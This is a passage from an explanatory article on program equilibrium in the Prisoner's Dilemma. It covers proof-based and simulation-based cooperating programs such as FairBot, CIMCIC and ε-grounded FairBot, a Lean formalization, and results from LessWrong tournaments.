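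The result also doesn't require certainty about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues define a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With a large enough budget and q of at least 0.5, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

### How large is large enough?

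The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. A player deciding whether to submit FairBot would want to know whether it needs a budget of ten thousand characters or ten trillion, and that depends on the proof system, how it encodes programs and how long the programs are.

Searching for the proof also adds to the computation required, beyond the length of the proof itself. Critch and colleagues define FairBot with the simplest possible search, which goes through all strings in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^100 strings of just 50 characters, so no computer will ever finish a search of any useful length this way.

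The theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the text of the cooperation proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Each program still checks the proof before relying on it, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. But this approach requires a little of the coordination that CliqueBot needs, because a proof prepared for one pair of programs may not fit another. Critch and colleagues also conjecture that a FairBot using the search methods of existing proof software could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer, but they leave building one as an open problem.

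### Cooperating if my cooperation implies yours

Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which needs to prove only that if it cooperates, its opponent will too.

CIMCIC is unexploitable for much the same reason as FairBot. If it cooperates, it has found a proof that its cooperation implies the opponent's. That implication is therefore true, so the opponent must cooperate too.

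CIMCIC defects against DefectBot even though the sentence "if CIMCIC cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates" is true. It is true because CIMCIC defects, and in logic "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. But CIMCIC cannot find a proof of the sentence within its budget. If it did, it would cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects, and the sentence it had proved would be false.

Critch and colleagues prove that two CIMCICs cooperate if their proof budget, k, is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Adding a fixed number of characters, c, turns a proof that both cooperate into a proof of the conditional that each program looks for. If the original proof uses at most k/2 characters, the extended proof fits within the budget whenever k is at least 2c. So a short proof of mutual cooperation would lead both programs to cooperate, and the bounded version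 of Löb's theorem then implies that they do. The same method shows that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate with each other.

For exact copies, both halves of the conditional "if I cooperate, you do" are the same sentence, "CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC", and any system can prove that a sentence implies itself. The proof needs Löb's theorem only when the two programs have different code, because the conditional is then no longer trivial.

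### Payor's shorter route

Löb's theorem determines the outcome of these matches, but its proof relies on a sentence, Ψ, that has no obvious meaning for the players. Critch and colleagues concede that their explanation may be "somewhat intuitively unsatisfying" for this reason, and ask whether a proof could avoid Ψ by referring directly to itself.

The researcher James Payor found another way to avoid Ψ, which is to change what the program tries to prove:

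| Program | What it tries to prove |
|---|---|
| FairBot | You cooperate |
| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, you cooperate |
| Payor's FairBot | If it is provable that I cooperate, you cooperate |

Suppose programs 1 and 2 are differently written versions of Payor's FairBot. As before, A is the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B is the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1. Program 1 cooperates if it proves □A → B, and program 2 cooperates if it proves □B → A.

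1. If B is true, then □A → B is true, since a conditional with a true conclusion is always true.
2. So if B is provable, □A → B is provable.
3. Program 1 cooperates if □A → B is provable. Hence □B → A.
4. The same reasoning with the players exchanged gives □A → B.
5. Line 4 is the very sentence that program 1 was trying to prove. Program 1 finds this proof and cooperates.
6. Line 3 is the sentence that program 2 was trying to prove, so program 2 cooperates too.

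Lines 3 and 4 together are the first line of the proof for ordinary FairBots. That proof then needed Löb's theorem. The proof for Payor's programs doesn't, because it has just established exactly what those programs test for. It also needs no self-referring sentence beyond the programs' references to themselves, and it doesn't need fact 3, that whatever is provable is provably provable.

The general statement, Payor's lemma, is that if PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves P. The lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does, so it applies in fewer cases. It does not give a simpler proof that ordinary FairBots cooperate, so a player who wants the simpler argument has to submit the other program.

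Payor's FairBot is no less safe as a result. If it cooperates, it has found a proof of its conditional. PA can retrace the finite search that found this proof, so it is provable that the program cooperates. The conditional then guarantees that the opponent cooperates as well. In a version with a budget, the "provable" inside the test needs a slightly larger allowance than the search itself, because a proof that the program cooperates must describe the successful search and will be somewhat longer than the proof the search found.

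*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* works out each match level by level without written proofs, much as a truth table settles a question in ordinary logic. One level is the actual game. Below it is a player imagining the opponent, then the player imagining the opponent imagining the player, and so on down to a deepest level. At any level, a sentence counts as provable if it is true at every level further down. The deepest level has nothing below it, so every sentence counts as provable there.

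| Level, counting up from the deepest | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both cooperate | only FairBot cooperates |
| 1 | both cooperate | both defect |
| 2 and above | both cooperate | both defect |

At level 0, every statement counts as provable, including "DefectBot cooperates", so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. Because that statement is false at level 0, it no longer counts as provable at level 1, and FairBot defects from level 1 onwards. When FairBot plays another FairBot, their cooperation at level 0 makes cooperation provable at level 1, so they cooperate there too, and likewise at every higher level. The real outcome is the one that persists as more levels are added. Payor's FairBot produces the same two columns.

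In the table's calculation, the chain of reasoning has a bottom, where both FairBots cooperate by default. This also suggests why so many people guess wrong about what they do. They imagine the chain going down forever, with nothing to start it off.

According to Critch and colleagues, Barasz and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that uses this kind of calculation to run tournaments between dozens of agents. The program is fast because it never searches for a proof, but that also means it doesn't measure how long the proofs are. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem how to write a version that also reports the budget each match requires.

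### Checking the results by computer

These arguments are easy to get wrong by hand because they keep switching between what is true, what is provable and what is provable within k characters. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a version of the theory in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each step, checks every theorem, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

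An earlier Lean project by A. M. Berns covers the agents of Barasz and colleagues without limiting proof length, whereas Duclaux and colleagues include a length budget. Critch and colleagues assumed an unspecified extension of PA that met a list of efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues instead use one specific system, PA with two added symbols for the actions, and measure a proof by counting its symbols. In that system they again derive that two FairBots cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

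Critch and colleagues had explained the trap to a hundred computer scientists, but they made the same mistake in an exercise they marked as easy. They had defined a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and they gave mutual cooperation as its outcome against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues refute this using Löb's theorem. Because CooperateBot never defects, "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects" means the same as "I don't cooperate". A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. Löb's theorem covers self-fulfilling statements of this kind, so with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.

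Lean confirms that the theorems follow from the definitions, but a reader still has to judge whether the definitions describe the intended programs. Duclaux and colleagues keep this task manageable by using only ten definitions of their own and an existing library of mathematical logic. They prove their results without running the programs, because a complete search, though finite, would take far too long.

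Even in Lean, the theorem about two FairBots still uses the phrase "sufficiently large" instead of a number. Finding a number is related to the first open problem in Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians. If a system has a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long, then by Löb's theorem it also has a proof of P, and Levine asks how long the shortest such proof can be. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search is enough, not just that some finite amount is.

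For FairBot, Levine proposes starting with one specific proof system and encoding. The first task is to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, which presumably means proving within the system that the budget outgrows the argument's overhead. The next is to use "the repaired cooperation argument" to calculate a threshold above which two FairBots cooperate. In posing the problem, Levine doesn't explain what needed repair, but the conclusion stands because the Lean version contains a checked proof of it.

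Levine also suggests an experiment that needs no new theory. It would run the proof search on two short programs, using a weak proof system, and record the smallest search budget at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code. If it grows much faster than that, two FairBots of any realistic size could defect even though a proof of mutual cooperation exists, because neither can search far enough to find it.

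## How can two programs run each other without running forever?

A program can apply the conduct test without any proofs. It runs the opponent's program on its own code, waits for the answer and copies it. The simplest such program needs only one line. Call it the copier:

```
return opponent_program(my_code)
```

The copier cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, running one simulation each time. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that the copier would also do well if the players submitted their programs one after the other. Player 2 could read the copier, see that it copies its opponent's move, and earn 3 by submitting a program that cooperates.

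Suppose both players submit the copier. Player 1's copier runs player 2's copier to determine its action. Player 2's copier must first run player 1's copier, which runs player 2's again, and so on. Every run waits for the next one, so none returns an action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the code, as with two FairBots, but running the programs never produces either. A real computer would eventually fill its memory with unfinished runs and crash. If the rules count a program that never halts as a defector, each player earns 1.

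### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a random number. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves like the copier:

```
with probability ε:
    return Cooperate
otherwise:
    return opponent_program(my_code)
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. Player 1's side of a match might go like this:

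1. Player 1's program draws 0.62, so it runs player 2's program.
2. In this first nested call, player 2's program draws 0.35, so it runs player 1's program.
3. In the second nested call, player 1's program draws 0.81, so it runs player 2's program.
4. In the third nested call, player 2's program draws 0.04. It cooperates without running anything.
5. The second nested call copies that answer and cooperates. The first does the same, and so does player 1's real program.

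The chain has exactly three nested calls with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. The last run always cooperates and every run above it copies that move, so player 1 cooperates however long the chain is. Player 2's real program starts a separate chain with its own random numbers, and player 2 cooperates too.

The action the program takes without running its opponent has to be cooperation. If the program instead defected with probability ε, each program up the chain of simulations would copy that defection, and two such programs would always defect.

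Let L be the average number of runs in a chain, counting the first. The first run always happens. With probability 1 − ε it starts another run, which faces the same odds and so begins a chain that also averages L runs. Hence

L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.1, a chain averages ten runs, nine of them nested. About one chain in 200 goes past 50 runs, and about three in 100,000 go past 100. The chance that a chain goes past n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1.

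A random number is a better way to end the simulations than a counter, because the opponent could read the counter and exploit it. Suppose the program simulates ten levels deep and then cooperates. It would have to run the opponent on a version of itself with the counter set to nine. An opponent that defects against the version set to ten and cooperates with all the others would pass the simulation and earn 4 in the real game. With a random number, the opponent reads exactly the same code in both runs, so it cannot use the code to distinguish the simulation from the game that decides the payoffs.

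### Why the opponent should cooperate

ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with its copies, but an equilibrium also requires that no other program earns more against it. To check this, it helps to describe the payoff table in the way Oesterheld does for Filan: each player either takes 1 point or gives the other player 3. A player's payoff is therefore 1, minus 1 if that player cooperates, plus 3 if the other player does.

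Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p when it reads ε-grounded FairBot's code. Then:

1. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a simulated opponent, which cooperates with probability p. Its total probability of cooperating is ε + (1 − ε)p.
2. The opponent's average payoff is 1 − p + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p].
3. Multiplying out and collecting the terms with p gives 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

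If ε is below 2/3, then 2 − 3ε is positive, so the payoff rises with p and the opponent does best by always cooperating. At p = 1 the ε terms cancel and the opponent earns 3.

At ε = 2/3 the opponent earns 3 whatever it does, so cooperating is still a best reply but no longer the only one. Above 2/3, the opponent earns more by defecting against ε-grounded FairBot than by cooperating. With ε = 0.8, DefectBot would earn 3.4.

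The limit of 2/3 on ε depends on the payoffs in this table. The opponent loses 1 point by cooperating. Its cooperation secures ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation, worth 3 points, only in the fraction 1 − ε of matches in which FairBot runs the opponent, so cooperating is better for the opponent only if 3(1 − ε) > 1. If receiving cooperation were worth only 1.5 points, ε would have to be below 1/3.

With ε = 0.1 the opponent's payoff is 1.3 + 1.7p:

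| Opponent cooperates | ε-grounded FairBot cooperates | Opponent's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| half the time | 55% | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| always | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Oesterheld's result lets the players use different values of ε, as long as neither is above 2/3 and at least one is greater than zero. A program with ε = 0 is the copier, so one player can submit the copier if the other's program sometimes stops the chain. If the other program uses ε = 0.1, the chain averages about 20 runs instead of ten, because only every second run can end it.

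### The price of looking only most of the time

ε-grounded FairBot is not strictly unexploitable. DefectBot gets its cooperation with probability ε, and whenever that happens DefectBot earns 4 and ε-grounded FairBot earns 0. Among programs without randomness, a cooperating pair is in equilibrium only if both programs are unexploitable. Here a cooperating pair is in equilibrium even though both programs can be exploited. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot earns 4 in a tenth of its matches and 1 in the rest. The average of 1.3 is too low to tempt anyone away from 3.

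An opponent that randomises can exploit ε-grounded FairBot more often than DefectBot does, because its action in the simulation may differ from its action in the real game. When the opponent cooperates half the time, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects in 27.5% of matches. But FairBot also gains from the matches in which it defects and the opponent cooperates. An opponent that cooperates with probability p scores 4ε(1 − p) more than FairBot on average. This lead is largest for DefectBot, at 4ε, or 0.4 points here.

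Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest run in a chain corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. The payoffs also match if the repeated game ends after each round with probability 0.1, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 13 on average, or 1.3 per round. DefectBot earns the same 1.3 from ε-grounded FairBot in a single match.

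A player can reduce the loss by choosing a smaller ε, but the chains get longer in proportion:

| ε | Average runs against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.003 |

A thousand runs take very little time if each program is only a few lines long, but almost 17 hours if each program does a minute of work before it reaches this decision.

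It would be natural to make the program more careful by running the opponent twice and cooperating only if it cooperates both times. Two copies of that program would probably never finish. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the unfinished runs multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues work out the odds for programs that start two simulations at a time: when ε is below one half, the chance of halting is no more than ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine for ε = 0.1. (They avoid the problem by coordinating the random numbers that the simulations receive, which also lets their programs handle more than two players.)

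### Is it cheaper to run a program or to prove something about it?

Proof-based FairBot needs a formal system that can describe the opponent's program, and an opponent clear enough that a proof about it fits in the budget. ε-grounded FairBot needs random numbers and the ability to run the opponent on an input of its choice, but it doesn't need to analyze the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues, including Oesterheld, consider simulation more practical for this reason. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, but running it is routine. A simulating program also treats two opponents the same if they act alike against it, even if nobody can prove that they do.

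ε-grounded FairBot is easy to build, too. Oesterheld mentions a working version in Racket, a language in the Lisp family.

Oesterheld also argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. This is clearly true if the program searches through proofs in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can start with the hypotheses most likely to end the loop early, such as the claim that both players will cooperate, and can finish faster than a long chain of simulations.

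Critch and colleagues acknowledge, however, that verification gets slower as programmers get more freedom in how they write their programs. They leave open how far two implementations can differ and still reach cooperation in a reasonable time. So proof looks faster between programs written to a common standard, while simulation looks safer against a stranger's program that nobody has analysed.

Filan makes the related complaint that long chains are wasteful. Two proof-based programs are done once they have their proof, whereas two ε-grounded FairBots with a tiny ε call each other many times and always reach the same answer. Oesterheld largely agrees and suggests using a compiler, the software that turns source code into something a machine can run. Compilers already make code more efficient, and one that recognised an ε-grounded FairBot could pick the length of the chain at random instead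 of making all the calls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it could skip even that step, because every chain ends in cooperation.

Filan objects that such a compiler is checking for proofs. Oesterheld agrees that it checks for a few specific kinds of proof, but not that it does a general search. It seems sensible for a program to use whatever it can easily prove about the opponent and run the opponent to find out the rest.

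### Opponents that are slow or never stop

Proof has a clear advantage over simulation when the opponent takes a long time to run. If an opponent counts to a trillion and then cooperates with everybody, a short proof can show that it will finish counting and cooperate, so FairBot can cooperate without doing any of the counting. ε-grounded FairBot usually has to simulate the whole count.

If the opponent never halts, FairBot still stops and defects when it reaches the end of its proof budget. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs forever along with the opponent. The effect of running forever depends on the rules. If it counts as defecting, the opponent does no better than DefectBot. Filan describes a tournament with a harsher rule, which disqualified any program that ran for too long. Under that rule, an opponent could use nearly all the permitted time before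 answering, and a program that had to run it first might then exceed the limit.

A deadline keeps the programs from running forever and makes the simulation resemble a proof search with a budget, but it can't replace the random number. Suppose two copiers each run the other for at most one second and defect if they have no answer by then. Each starts a chain of simulations that would never end on its own, so time runs out and both defect. Adding a deadline to ε-grounded FairBot works better, provided that ε is large enough for most chains to finish in time.

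### An attempt to avoid the nested runs

The essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to eliminate the long chains by testing for a different property, niceness. A program is *nice* if it won't try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. A program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against the rest would itself be nice, so two of them should cooperate without either simulating the other.

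The first test for niceness runs the opponent against CooperateBot. ε-grounded FairBot passes quickly, since CooperateBot always cooperates with it. But an exploiter can also pass by cooperating only with programs that ignore their input, as CooperateBot does, and then defect in the real game. No adjustment to this test would help, because an opponent that can read code can always recognise a simple test program.

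The second design edits the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces any simulation of itself in that code with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. ε-grounded FairBot passes this test too, because after the edit it cooperates on both of its branches. The check is a form of proof, but an easy one, because the edit removes the circular dependence between the two programs.

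The editor must replace only the simulations that show how the testing program treats the opponent itself. If it replaced every simulation with "cooperate", an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot would appear to cooperate, although in the real game it defects against any sensible program. The rules must also stop programmers from hiding the simulations that should be replaced, for example by simulating a renamed copy of the testing program.

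Even if all this worked, the author sees two problems that no further patch would fix. One is that the program and its copy defect against each other. The program inspects its opponent but never simulates it, so the editor has nothing to replace and the check is inconclusive. The editor could also replace inspections with "cooperate", but the testing program inspects an altered copy of its opponent, so the replacement would have to cover altered copies too. An exploiter could then rewrite the testing program's code so that it always defects, inspect that version, and have the editor mark the result as cooperation.

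The other problem arises with a program called BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the answer, and defects if there isn't one. The inspector correctly identifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. But if the inspection takes longer than a second, BudgetBot stops the simulation without an answer and defects. The inspector then earns 0, even though BudgetBot would have cooperated if the inspection had finished in time.

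The essay notes that BudgetBot can also run out of time against ε-grounded FairBot, though this does less damage. The inspector checks what BudgetBot would do if it believed the inspector would cooperate. ε-grounded FairBot instead runs BudgetBot on ε-grounded FairBot's code, and BudgetBot will usually run out of time there too. If BudgetBot always runs out of time, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it no more often than with DefectBot. Both players lose the 3 points they could have had, but ε-grounded FairBot still averages 1 − ε, while the inspector gets nothing.

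## Do programs built in different ways cooperate with one another?

The main argument for replacing CliqueBot is that players shouldn't have to agree on a file beforehand. But two players who choose the conduct test can still apply it differently. One might submit FairBot, which relies on proof, and the other ε-grounded FairBot, which relies on simulation. BudgetBot and the inspector also used different methods, and BudgetBot defected although both were willing to cooperate.

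### Ten pairings

Oesterheld examined four programs: FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot. They form ten pairings, counting each program against its own copy. Earlier papers had settled six of these, and Oesterheld proved the other four in 2022. Any two of the programs cooperate and are in equilibrium under two conditions:

- ε is above 0 and no more than 2/3.
- θ, a threshold that Oesterheld added to PrudentBot, is no more than 1 − ε.

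The table shows the payoffs for ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, with CliqueBot added. Each cell lists the row program's payoff first.

| | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
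| **CliqueBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.3, 0.9 | 3, 3 |

CliqueBot defects against all four. ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with it by chance in a tenth of their matches, so CliqueBot earns the same as DefectBot would.

To see why FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and G the sentence "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers". PA proves each of these lines:

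| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □G → F | FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of G |
| 2 | F → G | ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot |
| 3 | □G → G | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G | Löb's theorem, applied to line 3 |

FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. Oesterheld explains this by likening ε-grounded FairBot to a copy of FairBot. FairBot gets its own action back, so line 3 has the same form as when FairBot plays itself.

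PA has no built-in notion of probability, so Oesterheld treats a randomising program as an ordinary program that receives an endless string of random bits as extra input. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. Line 2 then needs only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and all other strings. Cooperation follows in both cases, so the proof doesn't need to calculate a probability.

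This match also avoids the long chains that two ε-grounded FairBots produce, because ε-grounded FairBot runs FairBot at most once and FairBot searches for a proof without running anything. However, ε-grounded FairBot usually has to wait for FairBot to finish its search.

The proof that CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other is even simpler. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This implication is line 2 of the table with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, and it follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code. CIMCIC therefore cooperates without needing Löb's theorem.

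Cooperation between PrudentBot and CIMCIC is harder to prove, because PrudentBot also requires a proof that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove this, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, CIMCIC would find the proof it looks for and cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore searches for this proof in PA+1. Once it finds the proof, it treats CIMCIC as FairBot would, and both cooperate by Löb's theorem.

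Oesterheld's proofs put no limit on how long the programs search for proofs. This makes little difference for FairBot, since a large enough limit gives the same result. Oesterheld notes that for PrudentBot the choice of which proofs to search matters more and leaves open problems.

### When the parameters clash

The original PrudentBot would never cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version only requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

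Suppose player 1 submits PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 and player 2 submits ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1.

1. ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9. This is less than 0.95, so PrudentBot cannot find the proof it needs, and it defects.
2. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs PrudentBot, sees it defect and does the same.
3. PrudentBot earns 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.
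4. ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

They would have earned 3 each if θ had been 0.9.

This problem is much easier to avoid than CliqueBot's, though it looks similar, with two mismatched numbers instead of two mismatched comments. Player 1 could have set θ to 0.9, or player 2 could have set ε to 0.05. If both had made these changes, the programs would still cooperate, because 0.9 is less than 0.95. If two players with mismatched CliqueBots each adopted the other's file, their programs would still be mismatched.

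Player 1 doesn't need to guess the opponent's ε. In any of Oesterheld's equilibria ε is at most 2/3, so a threshold of 1/3 is always low enough. The main purpose of PrudentBot's second requirement is to make it defect against CooperateBot, and it would still do so, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot.

Oesterheld calls the results reassuring because the four programs cooperate even though they differ in approach as well as in wording. But the results are limited evidence about how programs designed independently would treat one another, because the researchers who designed these four had built on one another's papers.

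### Programs that reward cooperation they can verify

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a result for a much larger class of programs. The definition uses an increasing function G, which gives a program additional room to search when its opponent's code is long. A program with budget k is *G-fair* if it provably follows this rule:

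> If a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters shows that the opponent cooperates with me, I cooperate.

FairBot is G-fair if it searches proofs up to that length. CooperateBot is G-fair too, since it cooperates whether or not such a proof exists. PrudentBot is not, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove. G-fairness therefore specifies when a program must cooperate but doesn't guarantee that the program is safe.

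Critch proved that any two G-fair programs cooperate if G grows fast enough and both have large enough budgets, even if the budgets differ. How fast G has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is described in the formal system's own terms. If the length increases only in proportion to the original, which Critch considers realistic for proof software, then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An opponent with 1,000 characters of code would then add 7 million characters to the search limit.

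The proof applies the bounded version of Löb's theorem to the statement "these two programs cooperate whenever both budgets are above k". Suppose this statement has a short proof. Inserting the two actual budgets makes the proof somewhat longer. But each program's code contains its budget, so a larger budget also means longer code and a larger allowance from G. The longer proof therefore still fits within both search limits. Each program finds it and cooperates, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem then shows that the statement holds without assuming it has a short proof.

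The theorem shows that a threshold exists for each pair of programs, but it doesn't give a player one budget that works against every G-fair opponent. A FairBot with a budget of a billion characters could meet a G-fair program for which the threshold is two billion, and they might both defect.

### Twenty-one strangers

Neither theorem predicts what people will submit if nobody tells them which programs to use. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot tournament on the online forum LessWrong. Entrants wrote functions in Scheme, a language in the Lisp family, and each program received its opponent's source code. Every program played every other program once, with ten seconds to choose an action. A program that ran out of time never did better than it would have by defecting.

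CliqueBot had no partner to cooperate with under the rules, because entrants couldn't copy one another's code and programs didn't play themselves. In each match, two programs scored 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0. Each program played 20 matches, so each would have scored 40 points if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected.

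According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The average score was about 29, and even the winner scored only 39, one point less than every entry would have scored if all had cooperated.

One match per pair left a lot to luck. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader later ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which changed the order considerably:

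| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | chose at random, 50% each | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | chose at random, 50% each | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | copied a simulated opponent if it passed another check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against the rest | 33 | 37.08 |
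| three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |
| HonoreDB | tested the opponent against a disguised DefectBot, then copied it | 23 | 26.43 |

In the original run, Sy's program happened to cooperate only once. A program that cooperates 20% of the time has about a 7% chance of cooperating at most once in 20 matches.

Random programs also cause problems for programs that simulate their opponents. Suppose a copier meets a program that tosses a coin to choose its action. The copier runs the opponent and copies the result of one toss, but the opponent tosses again in the real game. The two actions are therefore unrelated, and each program averages 1.5 points. DefectBot would average 2 points against the same opponent, which would average 0.5.

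Quinn's program came first in the reruns by exploiting a popular shortcut, which was to test an opponent by running it on CooperateBot's code instead of one's own. This is quick and avoids the endless loop. The sample entry in the tournament's announcement used this test and cooperated if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Quinn's program would cooperate in the test and then defect in the real match. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent trying to simulate it might run out of time. Its average score implies that about seven of the 17 opponents other than the CooperateBots cooperated with it in a typical run.

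JustBot has the same weakness, because it too tests how the opponent treats somebody else.

selbram's program came closer to a real conduct test, and selbram expected to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them. It ended up defecting in every match of the original run. Its additional check was supposed to screen out programs that didn't seriously simulate their opponents, and it did this by looking at whether the opponent could reproduce its own code exactly. HonoreDB's program also copied its simulated opponent, and it cooperated with selbram's program but got a defection in return. HonoreDB suspected that the check was responsible, since a self-reproducing program often generates a working copy whose text differs slightly from the original. If so, two people had written much the same conduct test independently, and a difference in wording kept them apart after all.

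Other entries failed for more ordinary reasons. An entrant called nshepperd wrote a program to find out whether the opponent would cooperate if the program did, but it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. Another entrant noticed before the tournament that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

The tournament is poor evidence about FairBot, since nobody submitted a working proof search and few submitted a working simulation. It does show that a program that tests how opponents treat it needs opponents willing to cooperate. When most opponents are random, broken or trying to exploit it, the test mainly protects the program from losses, which is why selbram's program did well. In 2018, Oesterheld tested the Racket version of ε-grounded FairBot in a transparent Prisoner's Dilemma tournament.

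### A tournament built for simulation

A second LessWrong tournament in 2014 removed many of these technical obstacles. Programs could no longer read their opponents' code, but the organiser gave them a function that ran the opponent under chosen conditions and with a time limit. Each match lasted 100 rounds, so programs could respond to earlier moves. After every program had played all the others, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the process repeated until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

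Eleven programs entered, and this time programs that simulated their opponents won. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with one another throughout. Their authors had written them separately and in different ways, but all three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

Checking whether an opponent would punish defection is slightly different from checking whether it cooperates with you. CooperateBot always cooperates and never retaliates, so it passes the second test, but a program that checks for punishment would defect against it. For opponents that do retaliate, the two tests usually lead to the same action.

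One pair of programs still failed to cooperate. In the first round, SimpleTFTseerBot simulated the last round, and it defected from then on if the opponent would defect there. DMRB, one of the three usual finalists, checked whether its opponent was simulating it and defected in the last round if it wasn't. SimpleTFTseerBot didn't simulate anything in the last round, so DMRB would have defected against it then. SimpleTFTseerBot's simulation predicted this, so it defected immediately. DMRB retaliated, and they defected against each other for the rest of the match, earning about 100 points each instead of 300. SimpleTFTseerBot never survived the first stage of the tournament.

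The 2014 results are better evidence that independently written programs can cooperate with one another, but some of that cooperation was due to repeated play. Programs that only played tit for tat could cooperate in most rounds without simulating anything. In a one-shot game, a program has no earlier behaviour to rely on when its simulation returns no result.

### When language models write the programs

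Language models have since made it much easier to analyse an unfamiliar program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which people had written for a public library. They asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

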